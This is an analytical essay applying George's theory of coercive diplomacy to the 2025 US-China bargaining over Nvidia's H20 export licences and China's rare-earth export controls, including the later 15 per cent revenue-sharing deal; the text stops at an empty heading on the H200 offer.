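# AI chips and rare earths as bargaining levers between the United States and China in 2025

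## George's conditions for coercive diplomacy, and the two levers

Coercive diplomacy is the use of threats, often combined with inducements, to persuade an opponent to stop or undo an action it has already begun. In 2025 the United States and China each used export controls in a similar way. The US government began requiring a licence for sales to China of the H20, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and reversed course about three months later. China restricted exports of rare earths, seventeen metals used in strong magnets, electronics and weapons, and then partly eased the restrictions. Officials on both sides tied the controls to trade talks. Scholars developed the theory mainly from military crises, in which the threat was an air strike or an invasion. Their findings may not carry over to a dispute in which each government threatens to withhold goods that its own companies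 want to sell.

### What George meant by the term

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed most of the theory. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), by George and William Simons, is its fullest statement and the second edition of a book first published in 1971. The theory rests on the reasoning that a target will give way if it believes the threat behind a demand and if the threatened harm outweighs what it would gain by carrying on. George thought this sound but incomplete, because a policymaker cannot use it to predict whether a particular opponent will believe a particular threat.

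George used the term "coercive diplomacy" only for defensive threats, meaning those intended to make an opponent stop or reverse something. Deterrence aims to prevent an action that the opponent has not yet taken. George used "blackmail strategy" for offensive threats, which a state makes to force a victim to hand over something of value. The economist Thomas Schelling had already coined a broader word, "compellence", for threats meant to make an opponent act, whatever the purpose. George avoided it partly because it covers both defence and offence, and because it suggests relying on threats alone, when he also wanted room for persuasion and compromise.

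Defensive coercive diplomacy can have three aims, each harder to achieve than the last. The coercer may ask the opponent to stop short of its goal, to undo what it has already done, or to change its government.

The line between defence and offence is the weakest part of the scheme. In *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, a generally admiring review of George's work, Levy (2008) notes that the two sides in a dispute will rarely agree on who is defending. Levy's counterexample is Hitler, who in the later 1930s made a series of limited, specific demands, backed them with threats and sometimes promised that the latest would be the last. This was plainly aggression, but it worked in the same way as defensive coercion. Levy concludes that George's conditions also apply to offensive threats, but that these should succeed less often because people fight harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain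 of the same size. The difficulty of agreeing on who is defending matters for 2025, when each government could present its measures as a response to an earlier one by the other.

### The coercer's choices

A government that wants to turn the general idea into a policy has four decisions to make:

- what to demand;
- whether to create a sense of urgency, and how;
- what punishment to threaten, and how to make the threat believable and painful enough;
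- whether to offer an inducement as well, and which one.

George put particular weight on the demand, because it affects how much each side cares about the outcome. If the coercer asks for something that matters more to itself than to the target, it has what he called an asymmetry of motivation in its favor. If the demand goes beyond the coercer's own vital interests and infringes on the target's, the target has the advantage. An inducement, from a face-saving gesture to a real exchange of concessions, can shift the balance back. George observed that adding one can sometimes achieve what threats alone cannot.

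Different answers to these questions produce four variants of the strategy. An ultimatum combines an explicit demand, a deadline and a threat of punishment. In a tacit ultimatum, at least one of those elements is implicit. In a gradual turning of the screw, the coercer announces that pressure will rise step by step but sets no deadline. In try-and-see, the mildest variant, the coercer makes a demand with no explicit threat or deadline and waits for the result before taking another step. Governments often shift from one variant to another, sometimes without noticing. Export controls suit the gradual variant because officials can add one product or company to a list at a time.

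### The eight conditions and the evidence for them

By comparing historical cases, George and Simons arrived at eight conditions that favour success:

- The coercer has a clear and consistent objective.
- It cares enough about the matter to accept the costs and risks.
- The target believes that the coercer cares more than it does itself.
- The target feels that it must respond quickly.
- The coercer has strong political leadership.
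- It has adequate support at home and abroad.
- The target fears an escalation that it would find unacceptable.
- The terms for ending the crisis are precise.

George and his colleagues considered four conditions for coercive diplomacy especially significant: the target's belief about relative motivation, its sense of urgency, its fear of escalation, and the clarity of the settlement terms. The first three depend on what the target believes, so a coercer can be resolute and still fail because the target does not see that resolve.

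The evidence comes from seven attempts by the United States.

| Target | What Washington wanted | Inducement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Withdrawal from China and an end to regional ambitions | Modest | Failure; war |
| Communist forces in Laos and their backers, 1961–62 | A ceasefire and a neutral Laos | Substantial | Success |
| Soviet Union, over Cuba, 1962 | Removal of the missiles | Substantial | Success |
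| North Vietnam, 1965 | An end to its campaign in the South | An offer in a public speech | Failure |
| Libya, 1980s | An end to support for terrorism | Little or none | Ambiguous |
| Nicaragua, 1980s | A change in the Sandinista government | Little or none | Ambiguous |
| Iraq, 1990–91 | Withdrawal from Kuwait | Little or none | Failure; war |

Only Laos and Cuba showed all four of the significant conditions. No other case clearly showed more than one.

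President Kennedy used threats and concessions in a different order in the two successes. In the Laos crisis, he first signalled that he would settle for less than his predecessor had wanted. He had to add threats after the Communist side rejected the US-backed proposal and launched a new offensive. In the Cuban crisis, eighteen months later, he made threats first and did not discuss concessions until he had convinced the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he was serious. He kept his demands narrow in both crises. In Cuba, he demanded the removal of the missiles but not the end of Fidel Castro's government or of Soviet influence on the island.

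On the evidence of seven cases, George and Simons regard no single condition as sufficient and, with very few exceptions, avoid calling any of them necessary. They also concede that the milder variants of the strategy create no urgency by definition, so the finding on urgency does not show whether a coercer needs an ultimatum to succeed. Levy adds that the sample contains only crises in which a government chose to try the strategy, which may hide the effect of whatever led it to try. Both clear successes also involved the same American president and the same Soviet leader within about two years, so a pattern that rests on them could partly reflect those two men.

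George's conditions are best used as a checklist. Even then, he held that explaining any case satisfactorily requires good evidence about how both sides made decisions. For 2025, the public can see statements, regulations and shipments, but has little record of what leaders in Beijing or Washington privately believed.

### The oil embargo of 1941

The American oil embargo on Japan is the most similar of the seven cases to 2025, because the United States tried to coerce a rival by cutting off an input the rival could not do without. Japan depended heavily on American oil. Washington wanted Japan out of China, but President Roosevelt delayed an embargo because he and his advisers thought Japan might respond by seizing the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

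The embargo came about anyway, in late July 1941, through the licensing system. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, chaired the interdepartmental committee that handled Japan's requests for petroleum licences, and he refused to grant them. Roosevelt had decided otherwise but had communicated his decision only loosely. When he and the secretary of state found out about the refusal, they let it stand.

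In George's terms, the embargo amounted to a tacit ultimatum. It was the escalation Japan's leaders had feared most, and it gave them a strong sense of urgency. They believed they had only two options, to restore the flow of oil through diplomacy or to go to war. Negotiators in Washington could not find terms that both sides would accept. Tokyo decided to attack by early December unless the Americans softened their demands. The planned targets included US bases in the Philippines and at Pearl Harbor, as well as the Dutch East Indies.

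George and Simons attribute the failure mainly to the size of the demand. Japan's leaders would have had to give up their conquests and their hopes of dominating the region, and they preferred to fight a stronger opponent, even though they knew this was very risky. In that situation, urgency worked against the United States. George and Simons also think Roosevelt wasted a good instrument. In their view, skilful control might have made access to oil a bargaining lever, to be loosened or tightened as talks went on, and some of Japan's civilian leaders might have accepted an interim arrangement with suitable assurances. They acknowledge that some people think the war was coming in any case. Still, the episode shows that a supply cut can do the intended damage and fail anyway, and that an official who controls licences can turn an inducement into a punishment without a decision from the top.

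### Can economic pressure do the job alone?

The 1971 edition listed "usable military options" among the favourable conditions, but the 1994 edition left this condition out. Some of the newer cases and Paul Gordon Lauren's historical survey of ultimatums had persuaded George and Simons that a state can sometimes apply coercive pressure by non-military means. They also wanted a list that would fit any situation where a government might consider coercive diplomacy.

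That change opens the theory to tariffs and export controls, but the book contains no clear example of purely economic coercion succeeding. Both clear successes involved military threats. In the Gulf crisis, the United Nations began with increasingly severe sanctions on Iraq, a gradual turning of the screw, then switched to an ultimatum backed by the threat of war before it was clear whether sanctions would have been enough. Most of Washington's European allies declined to join economic sanctions against Libya, and several adopted them only after American air strikes.

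Two later bodies of work help fill the gap, one on the promise that has to accompany a threat and the other on where economic threats get their force.

George and Simons noted that a target may want reliable assurances before it gives in, because it fears that the coercer will accept the concession and then demand more. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, built a theory around this problem in the article *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) and the book *The Art of Coercion*, with its introduction, *When Do Threats Work?* (2025). He starts from the poor record of American threats, which have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on the method of counting. Scholars usually blame threats that were too weak or not believable. Pauly argues that a target must also believe that its own behaviour determines whether it is punished. If it expects punishment whatever it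 does, it has no reason to comply.

Steps that make a threat more convincing tend to make the promise of restraint less so, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. It gets worse when the coercer has several complaints at once, when other parties can punish the target independently, or when a concession would reveal something new that invites further demands. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, other governments wanted South Africa to give up its nuclear weapons programme and also to end apartheid, and its leaders saw that giving up the programme would bring no relief from sanctions while apartheid remained. Pauly's remedy for that situation is to attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that a partial concession earns partial relief. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that whether a target believes promises of restraint depends on the coercer's power and on its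 reputation for restraint.

Trade disputes between large economies are especially likely to become entangled with other disputes. If a government restricts a chip on security grounds while also fighting the same country over tariffs, the other side has reason to wonder which concession, if any, would get the restriction lifted.

Work on the sources of economic leverage begins with the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's (2019) idea of weaponized interdependence. They argue that as global networks of finance, information and production grow, newcomers connect to whichever bank, exchange or platform already has the most connections, so traffic concentrates in a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state needs domestic institutions that can give orders to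 the companies that run the hub, because geography alone does not confer this power. In their account, the United States and its allies could cut a country off from international financial messaging, but the United States had no comparable domestic institutions for cutting a country off from the internet.

Farrell and Newman distinguish this from the older idea of bilateral dependence, in which one country buys a good from another and has no other supplier. Rare earths arguably fit the older idea just as well, but the practical result is similar. Their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, describes the United States as learning what it is like to be a target. Farrell later wrote in the newsletter Programmable Mutter that China's October 2025 controls deliberately copied American methods.

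A chokepoint explains why a threat would hurt, but whether the target complies still depends on George's conditions. A chokepoint also may not last. Farrell and Newman describe the networks that create chokepoints as hard to change in the short to medium term, but allow that they may change in the longer term.

### The H20

The H20 exists because of American export controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs them, restricted sales to China of Nvidia's leading AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which stayed within the rules by exchanging data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS restricted the A800 and H800 in 2023, and in November of that year Nvidia announced three more chips for the Chinese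 market, including the H20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

The 2023 rule scored chips by total processing performance, which reflects how many operations a chip can carry out per second. The original threshold was 4,800. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, officials probably added a lower threshold of 1,600 because they worried that Chinese companies could train large models on greater numbers of weaker chips. For chips scoring between the two thresholds, the need for a licence also depended on performance density, roughly the score divided by the chip's area. *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*, published by Tom's Hardware, lists the H20's score as 2,368 and its density as 2.9. That combination kept the chip outside the restrictions.

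Neither measure included memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, with data moving to and from it at up to 4 terabytes per second. This matters little for training a model, which depends mostly on raw calculation, but a great deal for inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, calculated before the launch that one of the new Chinese-market chips would run large language models over 20 per cent faster than the banned H100.

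By 2025 the H20's usefulness for inference had become a serious objection to selling it. In *The H20 Problem* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that inference was no longer a secondary activity, because newer models improve their answers by computing for longer and developers use model output to train the next generation. It counted pending orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. It also estimated that Huawei's best chip, the 910C, would reach only about 60 per cent of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei could make only a limited number. The think tank was campaigning for a ban and had reason to stress the chip's value, but orders of that size indicate that Chinese companies badly wanted a product that Washington could withhold in the spring of 2025.

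### Rare-earth magnets

China's lever, rare earths, is further back in the supply chain. The ones that matter most here are neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use to make very strong permanent magnets. An electric motor needs a magnetic field to turn current into motion, and a stronger magnet allows a smaller and lighter motor. These magnets go into electric vehicles, robots, data-centre equipment and weapons.

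After mining, workers crush and mill the ore and concentrate the useful minerals. A refinery then separates the mixed material into individual oxides. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, calls this separation the technical core of the process. Manufacturers then convert the oxides to metal, alloy it and make the magnets. A country with its own mine can therefore still depend on a foreign refinery.

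China's share rises at each stage of the supply chain. In 2024 it mined about 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths and refined about 91 per cent. It makes almost 95 per cent of permanent magnets, up from roughly half two decades ago, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. *Weekly Review 32/2026* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, puts China's share of refining at 84 per cent in 2025. That suggests a noticeable fall in one year, but it still leaves most magnet makers outside China with few other places to buy refined rare earths.

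## The April 2025 rare-earth controls, the H20 ban and its July reversal

China first used rare earths in the tariff dispute on 4 April 2025. Two days earlier, President Trump had announced a 34 per cent "reciprocal" tariff on Chinese goods, on top of the 20 per cent he had added since February. Beijing matched the new tariff and also restricted rare-earth exports. In *Announcement No. 18 of 2025*, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the customs administration required exporters to get a licence before shipping any of seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement took effect the same day.

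The list runs from raw oxides to finished magnets. It leaves out neodymium but covers neodymium magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium, which manufacturers often add to keep the magnets working when hot. The electric motors of the F-35 fighter need dysprosium for this reason, according to *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington's military primacy* (Matthews, 2025). MOFCOM applied the rule to every destination. It cited national security and non-proliferation obligations, made no demand and did not mention tariffs.

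Tariffs kept rising for another week, reaching 145 per cent on Chinese goods and 125 per cent on American goods. On 9 April, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. On 14 April, officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages in a *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US companies file with the securities regulator. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. The 2023 rule had set no limit on memory bandwidth.

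### What the controls cost

Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, but Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter to 27 April. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the ban and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in sales the following quarter. Nvidia could absorb this, since its revenue for the quarter to 27 April was $44.1 billion, 69 per cent higher than a year earlier.

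The harm to magnet users is harder to quantify. Chinese exporters reported by mid-April that they had stopped shipments while they waited for licences. By early June MOFCOM had approved only a small fraction of applications, according to *China's sanctions gambit* (Bohman, Wong and Ferguson, 2025), a brief from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. Carmakers, chipmakers, aerospace firms and defence contractors around the world faced delays, and some European carmakers and makers of medical equipment reportedly halted production. The evidence on American factories is less specific. Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, wrote that the suspension froze industries in the United States and Europe, but on 9 June Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, still described disruption to US production as a possibility.

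### Geneva and London

After talks in Geneva, the two governments agreed on 12 May to cut their tariffs for 90 days, the United States to 30 per cent and China to 10 per cent. In the *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), which the White House published, China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 2 April, but the statement does not list them. The American government thought the promise covered rare earths. The Chinese government maintained that its licensing rules targeted no particular country, which implied that they were not a countermeasure.

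Each side soon had grounds to accuse the other of bad faith. On the day of the Geneva joint statement, BIS warned companies that any use of Huawei's Ascend AI chips might break US export rules. *Back to the Future*, an analysis by the China research firm Rhodium Group, attributes China's subsequent withholding of rare-earth licences to this guidance. American officials accused Beijing of breaking the Geneva agreement by slowing shipments. Bohman and colleagues note that the licensing office may simply have received too many applications to handle.

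In late May BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell chip-design software to China. It also restricted jet-engine technology, nuclear materials and ethane, a raw material for China's petrochemical industry. The official reason was again security, and BIS told Cadence there was an unacceptable risk of military use. But *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics, says US officials imposed these curbs to bring China back to negotiations. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, more or less confirmed this on 11 June, when he described the American measures as leverage used in response to China's curbs on magnets.

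The late-May curbs therefore fit George's definition of coercive diplomacy well. Washington wanted China to stop holding back licences and offered to lift the new restrictions if it complied. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the United States would otherwise tighten controls on jet-engine parts or on Huawei. Washington set no public deadline, which makes this what George calls a "gradual turning of the screw".

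Negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June and agreed on a framework. On 27 June MOFCOM said it would approve eligible applications and that it expected the United States to lift certain restrictions in return, Caixin Global (2025) reported. According to a timeline by the law firm HSF Kramer, BIS withdrew its letter to Synopsys on 2 July, and reports the next day confirmed that it had also lifted the curbs on jet engines and ethane.

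This was a modest success for Washington. It gave up only measures introduced after Geneva, but in return it got a promise that American officials believed China had already made. China reportedly limited its new licences to six months. It also did not commit to clearing for export some specialised magnets that US military suppliers need, according to Reuters' *China Curbs on Rare Earths for US Weapons Weaken Trump's Tariff Hand* (2025).

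### Did the H20 ban begin as coercion?

The US government said it banned the H20 because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. This was technically plausible. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, noted that the H20 has fast links to memory and other processors, which are useful in a large cluster. The United States had restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers since 2022, and the Institute for Progress argued that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility that probably broke those rules.

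Neither Nvidia's filing nor any public statement from April contains a demand on Beijing. Two other details suggest that the licence requirement was an ordinary security control. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on China had warned the administration about the H20 in January, before the tariff war began. The requirement also covered other countries under a US arms embargo, which would have been pointless if the aim was to pressure Beijing.

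The evidence for a hidden bargaining motive is mostly the timing. BIS sent the letter five days after China announced its rare-earth controls, on a day when both governments were raising tariffs. Rhodium Group adds that BIS had not published a rule to follow the letter by July. That made the ban easier to loosen, but BIS had long used such letters for ordinary restrictions.

In June, officials denied that the H20 ban was open to negotiation. On 9 June Hassett offered to ease controls on other semiconductors but ruled out the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025). Two days later, when a senator asked about a possible exchange, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths". Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025) reported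 that he also cited the H20 ban as proof that the administration was getting tougher. On 12 June Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee under oath that he had not approved any controls to gain leverage in the trade talks.

On 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of H20 licences, and officials changed their account within a day. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Lutnick said, as quoted in Reuters' *Exports of Nvidia H20 GPUs to China Tied to Rare-Earth Shipments* (2025). Bessent called the H20 control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Asked again about a quid pro quo, Bessent said it had all been part of a mosaic.

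These statements are hard to reconcile. Bloomberg had reported in June that export controls were not open to negotiation in Geneva and that the ban on high-end chips was not open to negotiation in London. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), two senior House Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, told Lutnick that the administration had misled Congress in either April or July.

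China's account matches what American officials said in June. On 18 July, MOFCOM said that the United States had lifted restrictions in early July, as the two sides had discussed in London, and had recently approved H20 sales on its own initiative, CGTN (2025) reported. The newsletter Geopolitechs takes this to mean that the London deal covered design software, ethane and aircraft engines but not the H20. MOFCOM openly acknowledged one exchange of concessions, so it had no obvious need to hide another, although Beijing had reasons to avoid looking grateful for a chip it hoped to replace.

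The H20 ban most probably began as a security measure that officials later used in the trade talks. A ban can coerce only if the target knows what it must do to get the ban lifted, and there is no public sign that anyone told Beijing this in April or May. U.S. officials may have privately offered to lift it during the London talks.

### Why Washington reversed itself

The administration linked the H20's release in July to rare earths. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that each country had things the other wanted and that the chip was part of the overall negotiation. Rhodium Group also sees the reversal as an implicit admission that Chinese pressure worked. The order of events complicates this explanation, because China had promised to approve exports, and the United States had lifted its late-May curbs, before Trump released the H20. The chip may have been a delayed concession under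 the June bargain, or a new one to keep magnets flowing after the six-month licences ran out. Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025) reports that on 23 July Lutnick said the president had decided China could buy the chips "if things are going well". That sounds more like a reward for good relations than one side of a fixed exchange.

Lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, fits the dates better. He met Trump at the White House on 31 January, Fortune (2025) reported, and in April attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club that cost $1 million a head, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren. Over several months he testified before Congress and worked with Sacks, according to Fortune's (2025) summary of New York Times reporting. He saw Trump again on 10 July, four days before Nvidia's announcement. Trump had decided to lift the restrictions by the end of that hour-long meeting,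 according to the New York Times, which Krishnamoorthi and Meeks cite. "I don't think I changed his mind," Huang told reporters in Beijing, Newsday (2025) reported, and he attributed the decision to the two governments and their trade talks. He had an obvious reason to play down his part, since critics in Congress were accusing the administration of appeasing him. But his lobbying had failed in April and again before the London talks, so persistence alone does not explain why it succeeded in July.

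Huang had argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and officials now repeated the argument. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology and proposed to stay one step ahead of what China could build, TechCentral reported. Bessent suggested that Huawei already had an equivalent chip. Five weeks earlier, he had told the Senate that the H20 was a "very upper-end chip", and nobody in the administration pointed to a Chinese advance since then. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about magnets, because a chip that China could easily replace would have given the United States little leverage.

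George's insistence on evidence about decision-making matters here because a strong threat need not have caused what followed it. The rare-earth controls were clearly strong enough to worry Washington, but the only detailed account of the decision to reverse the H20 ban concerns a meeting with a company executive. The explanations are compatible. Most likely, Huang persuaded Trump at a time when the magnet shortage had made the administration eager for good relations with Beijing. If so, the bargaining-chip story was partly an explanation after the fact. This reading is tentative because it relies heavily on one newspaper's reporting of a private conversation.

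### Did China's controls undo the tariffs?

Announcement No. 18 contains no demand, but its timing made one fairly easy to infer. China issued it two days after the American tariff and on the same day as its own matching tariff. If China's purpose was to get Trump to withdraw his tariff, the controls were defensive coercive diplomacy in George's sense. MOFCOM could then vary the pressure by speeding up or slowing down approvals, without announcing anything new.

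China's retaliation backfired at first. Trump had warned that he would punish it, and he raised tariffs by a further 91 percentage points within about a week. By mid-May he had withdrawn all of that increase and suspended most of the original 34 per cent. Bohman and colleagues think that China's assertive response almost certainly influenced this retreat, but they also point to other causes, notably the market turmoil set off by Trump's global tariffs. China escaped the threatened punishment but, they observe, ended up in roughly the same position as countries that had not retaliated.

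The rare-earth controls can explain only part of the tariff cut agreed in Geneva. Companies began applying for licences in large numbers in late April, and most reports of idle factories date from late May and June, after the tariff cut. Fear of shortages may still have influenced American negotiators in Geneva. But China was also retaliating with a 125 per cent tariff, sanctions on American companies and a halt to Boeing deliveries, and nobody outside the talks can separate the effects of these measures from those of the controls. The controls had a clearer influence on the London talks, which American negotiators attended mainly to obtain rare-earth magnets.

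China also kept the controls after the United States cut its tariffs. Beijing saw this as consistent, because it had never described the controls as retaliation. To Washington, it looked like the problem Pauly describes, in which a target makes a concession and is still punished. The United States responded with the late-May curbs, so the weak assurance hurt China too.

### George's four weightiest conditions

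**Relative motivation.** Washington had good reason to believe Beijing was committed, because China had matched American tariffs up to levels that might have nearly ended trade between the two countries. The United States had also shown how much it needed the minerals by exempting them from its reciprocal tariffs. In June Trump raised the subject with Xi Jinping and then announced that China would supply "FULL MAGNETS". American resolve over chips was less convincing. In 2018 Trump had lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE at Xi's request, and by June 2025 his officials were openly trading away controls they had justified on security grounds a few weeks before.

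China's rare-earth controls were urgent even without a deadline, because factories that run out of magnets have to stop. The H20 ban put no comparable time pressure on Beijing. Chinese companies wanted the chip, and two sources told Reuters of a scramble to buy it in July, but officials described the ban as indefinite, which gave Beijing no reason to act by any particular date. The late-May curbs on software and aircraft parts were more pressing because Chinese companies were already using those products.

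**Fear of escalation.** Both sides could have escalated further. China required licenses for rare-earth exports but had not banned them. It had already gone from licensing to a ban with gallium, germanium and other minerals, whose sale to the United States it prohibited in December 2024. Washington could have extended its controls on jet-engine parts and Huawei. It is not known whether either leadership considered these risks unacceptable, but both accepted a truce without taking these steps.

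Clear terms were the condition both sides met least well. The Geneva statement did not specify whether rare earths were included, the governments did not publish the London framework, and no terms for ending the H20 ban appeared before it ended. The terms were clearest for the late-May curbs, which the United States was to withdraw in exchange for China approving export licences. BIS began withdrawing them five days after MOFCOM's announcement.

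## The revenue-sharing deal and China's reluctance to buy the chips

Washington promised Nvidia H20 licences in mid-July 2025, but the Commerce Department did not start issuing them until 8 August. That week Jensen Huang met President Trump at the White House and agreed to give the government 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China, according to press reports summarised in *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* (Oelofse, 2025). AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, accepted the same terms for the MI308, its chip for the Chinese market.

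Trump confirmed the deal at a news conference on 11 August (Ruwitch, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*, 2025). He said he had first asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had talked him down (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia, AMD to pay US government 15% of revenue*, 2025).

The government would receive $150 million of every $1 billion in H20 sales, leaving Nvidia $850 million before its own costs. To still keep $1 billion after the government's share, Nvidia would have had to raise its prices by about 18 per cent without losing any orders. The investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown had estimated in July that renewed H20 sales might add $15 billion to $20 billion to Nvidia's revenue that year. The government's share would have been $2.25 billion to $3 billion.

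The Chinese government would not have paid any of this money, and the deal required nothing else of it. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that the 15 per cent was an add-on to the trade truce and a chance to raise revenue.

### The legal objections

The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it rose with the value of the cargo rather than with their use of the harbour. A 15 per cent share of revenue has the same defect. The government cannot justify the share as a licence fee either, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids it to charge a fee in connection with a licence application.

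The government could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, but a payment required to get a licence looks a lot like a fee even if the company agreed to it. The government could also argue that a chip made in Taiwan and shipped straight to China never leaves an American state. That argument has some force against the constitutional objection but none against the statute. Nvidia was the obvious plaintiff, but suing would have put its licences at risk.

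The revenue-sharing deal involved very little money. In its August 2025 filing, quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia wrote that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 per cent of H20 revenue, and that it had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licences. Fortune (2025) reported that no regulation set out the requirement, and Nvidia warned investors that the arrangement could lead to litigation. By November, Nvidia's H20 revenue under the licences had reached about $50 million, according to a summary by Game Industry Library (2025). Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, gives a figure of about $60 million, 15 per cent of which would be $9 million. Its account of the licences does not mention a payment to the government.

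### Did selling an exception weaken the controls?

Geoff Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that if selling H20s to China endangers national security, the government should not allow it, and if it does not, there is no reason to penalise the sales. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, thought the revenue-sharing deal would signal to China and American allies that US security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, worried that it gave the government an incentive to license technology that would improve China's AI. Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, said it made US bans appear to depend on political whim, which she called "ruinous" for export controls.

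Gertz's dilemma leaves out the possibility that officials may judge a risk small enough to accept in return for some benefit. Governments tax many activities that they would not ban. But paying 15 per cent to the Treasury does not make a chip less dangerous, and Trump's account of haggling does not suggest that anyone had worked out what benefit would justify the risk.

The administration defended the deal by arguing that the risk was small. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had an equivalent. Lutnick, who wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, had dismissed it in July as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Bessent did not want Huawei to set the standard in other countries by building what he called "a digital Belt and Road". He also described the deal as a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries.

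Even old chips can keep developers using Nvidia, because switching would mean reworking programs they wrote with Nvidia's software. But that argument holds only if Chinese companies buy the chips in large numbers.

Krishnamoorthi's objection needs some qualification if the controls are to serve as leverage, because a government can trade away a control only if it is willing to lift it. The more serious problem was that Washington had negotiated with Nvidia, which had lobbied for the H20's release and was to pay for it. Beijing could reasonably conclude that it would do better to wait for American companies to get the controls loosened than to make concessions itself. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, expected the backlash in Washington to discourage further weakening of the controls, but four months later Trump agreed to the sale of a much stronger chip.

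### Beijing tells companies not to buy

China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, or hidden ways to access or control the chip from outside. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior technology advisers, had suggested that Nvidia's chips could include location tracking to combat smuggling, and a bill introduced in Congress in May would have required location checks. These proposals gave the regulator some reason to ask, but they are not evidence that the H20 already had such a feature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or "kill switches".

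In August, Chinese officials warned companies against using Nvidia chips in government-related work, according to a Bloomberg report that Gordon cites. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced, or safe. Wang expected private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to keep buying the chips because they needed them. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said H20 sales might reach $5 billion in a single quarter if political problems eased.

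Both expectations proved far too high. Nvidia earned $60 million under the licences, a little over 1 per cent of its H20 sales in the quarter before the April ban took full effect. Chinese pressure may not explain the whole shortfall, since the licences covered only certain products and customers. In October, Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's high-end chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, and blamed US restrictions.

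An inducement, in George's sense, works only if the target wants what the coercer is offering. Chinese technology companies wanted the H20, but the officials who decided what China would concede to Washington had other priorities. Refusing the chip also weakened the American threat to cut off sales, because withdrawing a product that China has stopped buying does little harm. Orders that go to Huawei instead help pay for a replacement. But the refusal also meant that Chinese companies had to manage with less computing power or find it elsewhere.

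Beijing's reluctance may have been industrial policy, intended to reserve the market for Chinese chipmakers until they could compete. Or it may have been a bargaining tactic, with Beijing turning down a mediocre chip in the hope of a better one. Trump had given it a reason to wait by saying, at the same August news conference, that he might allow sales of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, with their performance cut by 30 to 50 per cent. If Beijing was mainly holding out for a better chip, it should have bought more readily once one was available.

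### The H200 offer

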